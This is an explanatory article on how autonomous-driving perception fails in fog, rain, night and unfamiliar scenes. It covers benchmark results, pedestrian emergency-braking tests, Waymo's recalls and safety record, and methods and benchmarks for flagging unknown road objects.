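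Detection suffered much more at night. On BDD100K, a large set of American driving images, a threshold chosen on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold to bring the miss rate back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. At thirty frames a second, 117 per image is about 3,500 false boxes every second. Tracking would discard many that do not persist, and a planner can ignore those away from the car's path, but any that remain could make the car brake unnecessarily. No threshold could recover every object, because between 11% and 18% never received a matching box.

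Choosing a threshold for each kind of weather also requires the software to identify the weather. Attempts to do this from the camera images could not reliably detect fog. A second model was then trained to convert the detector's output into probabilities, which was meant to make weather labels unnecessary. Its calibration was excellent on the American images, but in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes it rated about 9% likely to be real were real. Because the model's probabilities were too low in fog, a threshold based on them would discard more real objects than the designer intended.

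### Detectors trained on clear days

Benchmarks of this problem began with artificially degraded images. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, adds computer-generated noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ordinary photographs and measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls. In *Seeing Through Fog* (2020), Bijelic and colleagues tested detectors on recordings from real roads in fog and heavy snow, and found that those trained on clean data also performed worse in these conditions.

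In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without further training on 3,134 real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines missed detections and false alarms across all thresholds and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the labelled object enough. The table shows how far each detector's score fell from its clear-weather score, as a range across the five.

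| Condition | All four object types | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

The first column gives cars, people, buses and trucks equal weight, even though the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The scores for those two types fell by 73% to 91%. The columns for cars and people are better evidence because they are based on far more examples.

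The small loss in fog is also misleading. Most of the detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, but the fog images contain only 23 buses. The clear and foggy images come from different collections, so the comparison mixes the effect of fog with differences in streets, cameras and the distance to the labelled objects. Koschmieder's law predicts little loss of contrast for a car 15 metres away in moderate fog, but a severe loss for the same car at 100 metres. An average across all distances can hide the effect of fog on distant objects.

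At night the detectors mostly failed by missing people. YOLO11m, which had the best clear-weather score, found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night, while about three-quarters of its "person" boxes were correct in both conditions.

Its confidence scores did not reveal this. The expected calibration error of all three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly lower at night than in clear daylight. This error does not count missed people, because they have no scores. The other two detectors were badly calibrated even in clear weather, and both got worse. DETR's error, for example, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

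### Distance and flicker

A simulator can hold the street fixed and change only the weather. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to drive a car towards a stop sign at 30 mph. Five detectors, all trained on everyday photographs, scored the sign at each distance. The team averaged the five scores and checked whether the average had reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. They tested 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then 1,056 harsher ones.

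Fog and low sun reduced detector performance the most. As fog rose from zero to two-thirds of the simulator's maximum, the scores of the detector shown in detail fell whether or not anything obstructed the sign. In every individual approach described at length, however, the sign is partly hidden or altered, so none shows the effect of weather alone, though comparing similar approaches helps to separate the causes.

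In one test, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather, and the average score did not pass 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres. With heavy rain added, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, so the ambulance accounted for most of the delay and the rain for about two metres. Fog had a much larger effect on a sign with altered colours and texture. At the stopping distance, the average score was 0.40 in clear air with a high sun and 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. The study used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, so it understates the danger in rain, when the car would have needed to detect the sign from about 51 metres away.

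Scores also rose and fell during an approach. At night in heavy rain, with the ambulance in place, the average score climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. In extreme rain with fog and a tree in front of the sign, the average passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, fell back, and did not settle until about 8 metres. When a score drops below the threshold, the planner no longer receives the object, and a car that has begun to brake may stop braking.

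Tracking can bridge short gaps in detection, but many trackers wait for several detections in a row before they accept a new object. Suppose a tracker requires three. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it finds the pedestrian in all of the first three frames 73% of the time. If fog reduces the detection rate to 50%, this happens only 12.5% of the time, and the car gets closer to the pedestrian while the tracker waits.

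Flicker also has causes other than weather. The altered sign produced it in perfect simulated light, and it also appeared in a test with a real car. The car carried lidar and radar, but the team used only its camera images. As the car approached a stop sign partly blocked by a person at 10 mph, the average score stayed high from 28 metres to 12, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7. At 25 mph, the average was zero at the stopping distance of about 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign, so a safety check that looks for disagreement between detectors would not have caught the error.

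These results cover only one type of object and detectors not trained specifically for driving. CARLA's weather is also simplified, and its cameras produce no motion blur. Each effect could be quite different in size on a commercial car.

### Reflective clothing at night

Tests of complete cars avoid some of these limits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studies automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. According to its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

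Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether more light or brighter clothing would improve automatic braking for pedestrians at night. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The crossing was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, the latter being the level US road authorities recommend. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar.

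Over 167 runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda 88% and the Subaru 2%. At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by an average of 84% for a dummy in plain black, and the Honda by 39%. Neither car slowed at all, in any lighting, for a dummy wearing strips that move with the joints, although such strips help human drivers to recognise a walking person.

Darkness alone cannot explain this, because both cars responded to the black clothing without strips under the same lamps. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the body into separate pieces that no longer looked human. The strips might also have reflected enough of the headlights' light to saturate part of the image. The reflective jacket is also very bright, yet the Mazda still slowed by 53% to 62% for it, which counts somewhat against saturation. The Honda did not respond to the jacket either, which fits both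 explanations.

The tests do not isolate the cause, because the researchers measured how much each car slowed but published no camera images, detections or confidence scores from inside the systems. They made no more than three runs for each combination of clothing, lighting and crossing direction, and sometimes stopped after two if a car did not respond. The failure could come from environmental noise, if bright reflections spoiled the image, or from a blind spot, if the training images included few people wearing reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey add that test organisations everywhere use similar dummies, which may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy's usual clothes. At least one of the two cars that did not respond to the dummy in reflective strips had radar, so radar did not reliably prevent the failure.

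Road workers usually wear their reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, and Kidd and Spivey did not know whether that would help. AAA, the American motoring association, tested four cars from 2024 and 2025 with a dummy in such clothing. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the clothing did not worsen the cars' performance by day. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Overall night performance had improved since AAA's 2019 tests, from no car avoiding the dummy to the cars avoiding it in 60% of runs in 2025.

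### Training on bad weather and cleaning up images

The most direct remedy is to train the network on more images of bad weather. Labelled images of fog are scarce, so researchers often add artificial fog to clear images by applying Koschmieder's law to each pixel's distance. The review *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* collects several results, all on a scale of 0 to 100. Sakaridis and colleagues raised a detector's average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, but tested it on only 33 images of real fog. Li and colleagues adapted a detector to artificial fog and raised its score in those conditions from 23.4 to 42.3. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also tested that method on real fog images from the DAWN dataset, where the two scores it compared were 20.4 and 21.4. Real fog is patchy and comes with wet roads and headlights, so a network can improve in artificial fog without improving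 much in real fog.

Real images seem to work better. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a YOLO detector retrained on real drives in 25 combinations of route, weather and light. Its average precision rose by 16% overall, by 29% in fog on highways and by 33% in direct sunlight on residential streets. A larger, slower model labelled the images, which keeps labelling costs low. But the retrained detector may miss the same objects as that model, because it would learn to treat an unlabelled person as background.

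Image restoration software can try to repair a foggy picture before detection by estimating the fog and dividing the remaining contrast by $e^{-\beta d}$. At 100 metres in the earlier example, this multiplies both the contrast and the noise by 20, so restoration cannot recover detail lost in the noise. It can still make a foggy image look more like the clear ones used to train the network. Liu and colleagues trained a detector together with adjustable filters for fog, colour and sharpness, and its score on real hazy images rose from 28.8 to 37.1. The same detector trained on the same images without the filters reached 30.8, so the filters contributed about six of the eight points.

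Retraining makes fog more familiar to the model, and restoration makes the image less unusual, so both mainly reduce epistemic uncertainty. They do not remove the aleatoric uncertainty that arises when noise hides the outline of a coat.

### When a second sensor helps

Lidar works in darkness, but fog weakens it severely because the pulse must travel out and back. If fog scatters the laser as strongly as visible light, the share of the pulse that survives the round trip is about $e^{-2\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the fog's extinction coefficient. With visibility of 100 metres, that is 5% for an object at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres. Droplets near the car also return echoes, and Vassilev and colleagues note that lidar may struggle to detect objects through heavy rain. Radar passes through fog almost unaffected because its waves are several millimetres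 long, far larger than a fog droplet. Raindrops can be nearly as large as the waves, so heavy rain weakens the signal and adds stray echoes. Radar and lidar signals can also bounce off several surfaces before returning, which may make an object appear in the wrong place.

Measurements of fused systems fit this pattern. *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of combining cameras with other sensors on aiMotive, a collection of real drives. The paper's own method had an average precision of 76.3 on highways and 76.0 at night, but only 44.2 in rain, where none of the seven scored above about 45. Fusion almost closed the gap between day and night, but rain remained a serious problem, probably because it affects both cameras and lidar. Some of the difference may come from the scenes themselves, because the rainy ones show different streets from the dry ones.

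That comparison has no camera-only version, so it does not show how much the extra sensors added. The same work also compares cameras alone with cameras paired with thermal sensors, which record heat. Networks labelled each pixel in street scenes recorded by day and night, and were scored on how well the labelled areas overlapped the true ones. The best network using only ordinary images scored 43.2, and one that also used thermal images scored 58.5. The two networks had different designs, so the thermal sensor may not account for the whole difference.

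Fusion works best when the software can identify which parts of each sensor's data are reliable. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that mud on a lens spoils only one region of the image, so discarding all the camera's data would waste the rest. They added eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault to simulated drives and recorded which parts of the data each fault damaged. Their network learned to estimate the damage and give the affected regions less weight, which improved its driving in CARLA when either or both sensors had faults. They compiled the list of faults themselves and acknowledge that it does not cover every real failure.

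Wang and colleagues estimate reliability with a large model trained on images and text. This raised the score in rain from 41.2, with the fusion method they started from, to 44.2. The complete system takes 0.64 to 0.70 seconds to process a frame on the graphics card they used, and a car at 67 mph travels about 20 metres in that time.

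## A truck towed backwards, chains, floodwater and closed freeways: Waymo's recalls

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. The scene was unusual because a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. Both cars carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Waymo's accounts do not mention glare, rain or darkness.

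### A pickup that did not go where it pointed

The tow truck was driving straight along the middle lane, which is only for turning. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup behind it was angled into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still angled the same way. Neither Waymo car had passengers, both were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

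The pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the trailing end, and they were turned to one side. Wheels roll in the direction they point, so the pickup swung round until these wheels lined up with the road, leaving its body at an angle. If the wheels were turned 20 degrees and sat 3.5 metres behind the tow hook, the pickup would travel straight down the road with its body 20 degrees out of line and its trailing end about 1.2 metres to the right.

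Waymo concluded that this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles had made its software mispredict the pickup's motion (*Voluntary recall of our previous software*, 2024). The software must have detected the pickup to predict a path for it, but its assumption about how a vehicle's heading relates to its motion failed. This assumption is very reliable in ordinary traffic. It is also useful, because the angle of a car pulling out of a parking space shows where it is going before it has moved far.

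Waymo has not published the forecast, but the geometry shows how large the error could have been. If the tow truck was moving at 10 metres per second, software that projected the pickup's motion along the line of its body would place it 6.8 metres to the left after two seconds, nearly two lanes over. A planner using that forecast would treat the Waymo car's lane as clear even though the pickup's trailing end would still be in it.

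The word "persistent" in Waymo's explanation matters because a forecast that relies too heavily on heading soon corrects itself when a car is only changing lanes and straightens within a second or two. The pickup never straightened, so software that made a fresh forecast from its heading in every frame would have repeated the error until the collision. Comparing the last few forecasts with the pickup's actual path could have exposed the error, since the Waymo car's lidar and radar measure position and speed directly. A detector for unknown objects would probably not have helped, because a pickup is a familiar object.

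Calling any of these scenes out-of-distribution is an inference from how the cars behaved, because Waymo's filings do not disclose the training data for the towed-truck recall or the later ones. Waymo also did not report the cause of the towed-truck defect on the form. It describes the truck's configuration as exceptionally rare, and it had driven only a little over 10 million driverless miles by the time of that recall. The training examples may have included no vehicles towed this way, or a few that millions of ordinary vehicles outweighed.

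### The same mistake in every car

Suppose one human driver in 100 would misjudge the pickup and hit it. If drivers make this mistake independently, two in a row will both hit it once in 10,000 times. But if one self-driving car misjudges the pickup, another running the same software and approaching in the same lane at a similar speed almost certainly will too, so two collisions are nearly as likely as one. Human errors are also correlated, because a confusing scene confuses many people, but less strongly, because drivers differ in experience and attention.

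When all the cars in a fleet share a blind spot, the harm depends on how many reach the scene before somebody clears it or stops the fleet. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. A power outage in San Francisco also made Waymo robotaxis shut down, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

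As a fleet grows, it also encounters rare scenes more often. Waymo counted about 221 million driverless miles in its five main cities by the end of March 2026 and more than 270 million three months later. At that pace, the fleet would encounter a scene that occurs once in 10 million miles every two or three weeks.

Shared software also lets one correction reach every car. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the Phoenix collisions, and by 12 January 2024 all 444 affected cars had it. Waymo owns the cars, so the recall it filed on 16 February mainly recorded a repair it had already made. But a fix that begins nine days later is too late to help a car that reaches the same truck within minutes. Only an immediate warning to nearby cars could have prevented the second collision, and Waymo does not mention one in its filing.

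### Gates and chains

Fixed obstacles have led to two recalls. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars that could fail to avoid a pole or similar object, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024). In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection, without specifying which in each crash.

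A chain across a driveway could cause either failure. Lidar measures distance along separate beams, arranged in rows. If neighbouring rows are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them at 50 metres is almost 9 centimetres, and a level chain 2 centimetres thick would usually hang inside it. At 19 metres, roughly the stopping distance from 25 mph in the stop-sign test described earlier, the gap is 3.3 centimetres and a row would hit the chain about 60% of the time. The car might therefore get its first reliable measurement too late to stop.

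Even when the lidar hits the chain, it may return only a few scattered points, as raindrops or a thin twig would. Software that ignores such points to avoid false alarms could also discard the chain. Gates are easier to detect but can move. Waymo has not said whether any of these problems occurred in its cars.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 May 2024 and soon cited seven collisions with gates or chains, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began, but the software release named in the recall came only in November 2024, 23 months after the earliest collision. Either the problem with thin barriers was harder to fix than the one with the towed pickup, or Waymo gave these low-severity collisions less priority.

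Waymo states that the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no collision rate from before or after the update. Installation ran from 7 November to 26 December 2024, and the last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December. The filing does not show whether that car already had the update.

### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and continued, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, that month. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Unlike the gate and chain filing, the flood filing leaves little doubt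 about which stage failed, because the system recognised the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

The car's sensors could not easily have measured the water's depth. Muddy water hides the road, so the same readings may fit a shallow puddle or a metre of floodwater. Training on more floods would not make the road visible, but it might teach the software to use other clues, such as a kerb disappearing underwater or other drivers turning back. Much of the uncertainty about depth is therefore aleatoric, and the car has to choose a safe action without knowing how deep the water is.

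Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but it does not make deep water passable. The threshold rule used earlier for the pedestrian in fog also applies here. If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above about 0.5%. It should therefore stop even if it is 99% sure that the water is shallow.

Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. If a needless stop were ten times as harmful as in this example, the threshold would rise to about 5%. This may be why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, but Waymo has not published the probability its software assigned or how much harm its designers assumed each error would do.

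Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times where fast roads were more likely to flood. The cars' response to water stayed the same while Waymo worked on a final remedy. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

The restrictions failed a month later, on 20 May, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the storm had flooded the city before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory, but that official alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast could predict. By 21 May Waymo had suspended service in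 Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, in addition to San Antonio.

One Atlanta passenger described what may be a different failure. Her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church car park while pulling over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is accurate, this car, unlike the one in April, did not slow down, so its software may have failed to recognise the water or classified it as harmless.

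### Cones, closure signs and a recurring fault

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, lists 13 times that its cars entered closed freeway construction zones. One entry happened on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Shared software would produce this clustering, although the filing does not give the exact locations.

In the six April entries, all in Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

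The May entries show how a system can detect objects and still misinterpret the scene. A car that drives between two cones may have detected both as obstacles to steer around. But the gap is closed to traffic only because the cones belong to a row, and the software has to recognize the row as a barrier. If it doesn't, a planner avoiding a slow or merging vehicle could choose the closed lane as the safest escape, because it may be the emptiest lane on the road. Waymo has not named the hazards its cars were avoiding.

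Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about a ride through a construction zone in May, with signs, lights and police in the distance. He said the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway.

Cones and closure signs are common, so any large collection of road recordings probably includes them. If these scenes were unfamiliar, it was more likely because of how the cones and signs were arranged on a freeway. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. More training data might improve recognition, but it would not by itself correct a planner that ranked the hazards wrongly.

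The June software update addressed both possible causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless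 freeway trips everywhere and recalled 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

These numbers show that the June update did not eliminate such errors. They do not show whether it reduced the error rate, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. The fleet had also grown, and its freeway service area had expanded in August.

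Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in the collision that prompted the recall, a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software to address the problem on 6 November.

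### New software, new maps or fewer roads

The table compares the six recalls over unusual objects and road conditions. Many cars are counted more than once, because Waymo recalls much of the same fleet each time.

| Recall | Cars | Reported fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of its motion | New software |
| Poles, June 2024 | 672 | Failure to avoid the object | New software and map |
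| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Detection or response | New software |
| Floodwater, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing instead of stopping | Weather limits and map changes, pending a final remedy |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Recognition, priorities or both | New software, better closure information, more remote help |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering and continuing in a closed lane | No freeway trips, pending a final remedy |

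Of these remedies, only new software can improve how a car handles the scene. Engineers must identify the fault correctly and find a solution that also works in cases they have not seen. The return of the freeway problem shows how difficult that is. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier Waymo update had failed to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses.

Changing a car's map can help it avoid a hazard that its perception system handles badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) shows that the company used a map change together with new software in the pole recall. This method works for objects that stay in place and closures that road authorities announce in advance, but not for a chain that somebody put up the same morning.

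Narrowing the operating conditions is the fastest remedy, because Waymo can do it before anyone understands the fault. A restriction is more reliable when Waymo can easily tell where it applies. Waymo can enforce a ban on freeway trips almost exactly, because maps show which roads are freeways. A ban on flooded roads is harder to enforce, since Waymo must rely on forecasts to predict where a sudden storm will leave deep water, and on the same perception system whose failures the ban is meant to prevent. Passengers also face longer trips without freeways, and can't travel with Waymo at all when it suspends service in their city.

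### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes in its five main cities than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

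These are the company's calculations, but they have some outside support. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re and that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year as the fleet grew.

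Waymo's data to March 2026 show a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes, or 47 fewer, which implies about three actual crashes against an expected 50. A count that small can easily vary by chance. Standard statistics for rare events give a plausible range of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. An 82% reduction would still be a large improvement. Fatal crashes are rarer still, so their rate is harder to estimate.

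The comparison also leaves out much of what led to the recalls. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the figures do not measure how safely the cars handle freeways. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, and the collisions with the towed pickup and with gates and chains injured no one. Waymo's cars can therefore have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers and still make mistakes that most human drivers would avoid.

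An average over past miles is also a poor guide to failures that affect many cars at once, because such a failure adds nothing to the average until it happens. If ten occupied cars drove into deep water during a sudden storm one evening, they could have more serious crashes than Waymo's fleet had in its first 221 million miles in those cities.

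## Tests with objects the network never saw in training

Waymo has not published what its networks computed when its cars reached a chain or a row of cones. But researchers can examine their own networks, and they have built test sets of images showing objects deliberately left out of the training data.

### A tiger labelled "person"

Most of these experiments use segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The networks are usually trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 19 classes, such as road, car and person. They give each pixel one of those 19 labels, even if it belongs to an object outside those classes, such as a sofa.

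In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave such a network a street scene containing a tiger, and it labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. This error might do little harm, because a car should brake for either.

The failure is worse if the unfamiliar object blends into its surroundings. A network may label a grey crate on grey asphalt as "road" because nearly everything in that part of the training images was road, and the planner then treats the lane as clear. A detector that draws boxes may drop the crate because it doesn't resemble any class closely enough to pass the threshold, so the planner again receives no information about it.

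A driving model's response to an unfamiliar object can depend on whether the object happens to resemble a familiar one. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) replaced pedestrians with animals in the CARLA simulator. Two driving models with object detectors were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. One of the models tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian when the animal's legs were clearly visible and looked human, and it drew the bounding box around the legs.

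### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that common networks can become more confident as their input becomes less like the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score changes at a constant rate as the input changes.

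Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. It eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, and stays there. From then on, the raw scores are

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the constants $a$ no longer change. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the confidence of the leading label approaches 1. If the constants are zero, the raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 used earlier become 8, 2 and 0 when the input doubles, and the confidence rises from 94% to 99.7%. When the input triples, it reaches 99.99%.

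The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical, which means that no two labels' scores may respond to the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result then holds for almost every starting input, provided the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images or prove that a network will be confident about a tiger. It does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar.

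The simple repair for miscalibration, dividing all the raw scores by a fixed number, does not solve the problem because the gaps between the scores still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, since these answers have high confidence. Hein and colleagues instead added images of random noise to the training data and trained the network to give every label equal confidence on them. This also lowered its confidence on some unrelated real images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that is mathematically guaranteed to receive most of the confidence far from the training data. Neither method guarantees that the network will flag a tiger in a street, however, because that scene is much closer to ordinary street scenes than random noise is.

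### Ways to flag an unknown object

The simplest method uses the confidence score itself. If $p_i$ is the softmax share for label $i$, the anomaly score of a pixel or image is

$$s = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

and the software flags anything above a chosen threshold. This needs no extra training, but it misses every object that the network mislabels with high confidence.

An energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it from the raw scores $z_i$:

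$$E = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

Here $T$ is an adjustable number, often 1, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The raw scores 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07. The scores −6, −9 and −10 give the same softmax shares but an energy of +5.93, because energy also depends on how low the scores are. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had confidence scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

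The tests applied both methods to a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence score also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones, while energy accepted 33%.

Other methods use the network's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes before it scores any labels. Engineers run the training images through the network and store the features of each image patch. The software then flags a new patch if its features are far from the nearest stored ones. Searching the stored features is slow, so Blum and colleagues also trained a second model to estimate how common a set of features was in the training data. The best version of this model scored highest of all their methods on one set of pasted objects, but lost almost half its score on a later set, for which they had blended the objects into the scene better.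 Patches that are unfamiliar but harmless can also be far from the stored ones. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, found that such methods did badly on images with varied road surfaces.

Engineers can also paste animals or furniture from ordinary photographs into street scenes and train the network to assign high uncertainty to those pixels. Liu and colleagues used miscellaneous web images in a similar way, and the share of unfamiliar images their network accepted fell from 33% to 3%. However, the network may learn only to recognise things that look out of place. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) point out that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the driving lane, although it looks the same in both places. They moved objects that already belonged in Cityscapes scenes onto the road, removed implausible results by hand, and trained their network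 on more than 6,000 of these images.

A further method looks for regions that no known class claims. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use a network that proposes around 100 masks, each with a label and a confidence score. They start by giving every pixel an anomaly score of 1. For each mask that has a known label and a confidence above 0.7, they update the score:

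$$S \leftarrow \min(S,\; 1 - m \cdot c)$$

where $m$ is the probability that the pixel belongs to the mask and $c$ is the label's confidence. A pixel of clear asphalt with $m = 0.95$ and $c = 0.98$ drops to 0.07. A pixel on a crate, where the road mask has $m = 0.1$, stays at 0.90. The software also fills in the outline of the road and treats any holes in the road mask as possible obstacles.

Cars and pedestrians leave holes too. To filter these out, Yan and Elger use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to compare each hole with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If CLIP gives one class a probability above 80%, the software lowers the hole's anomaly score to 0.05. These probabilities also come from softmax, so CLIP could give the wrong class a high probability, which would hide the obstacle again.

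### How road-anomaly benchmarks work

Fishyscapes (2019) was the first public benchmark of this kind for urban driving. Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes images. Since a network might detect the pasting instead of the object, they also used Lost & Found, a set of real photographs of small hazards on German streets. They kept the test images hidden and planned to add new objects from the web every three months, so that developers could not tune their methods to a fixed list.

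SegmentMeIfYouCan followed in 2021 with two sets of real images. Its anomaly track has 100 images with 26 types of object, which fit none of the Cityscapes classes and can appear anywhere in the picture. Its obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and its evaluation covers only pixels on the road.

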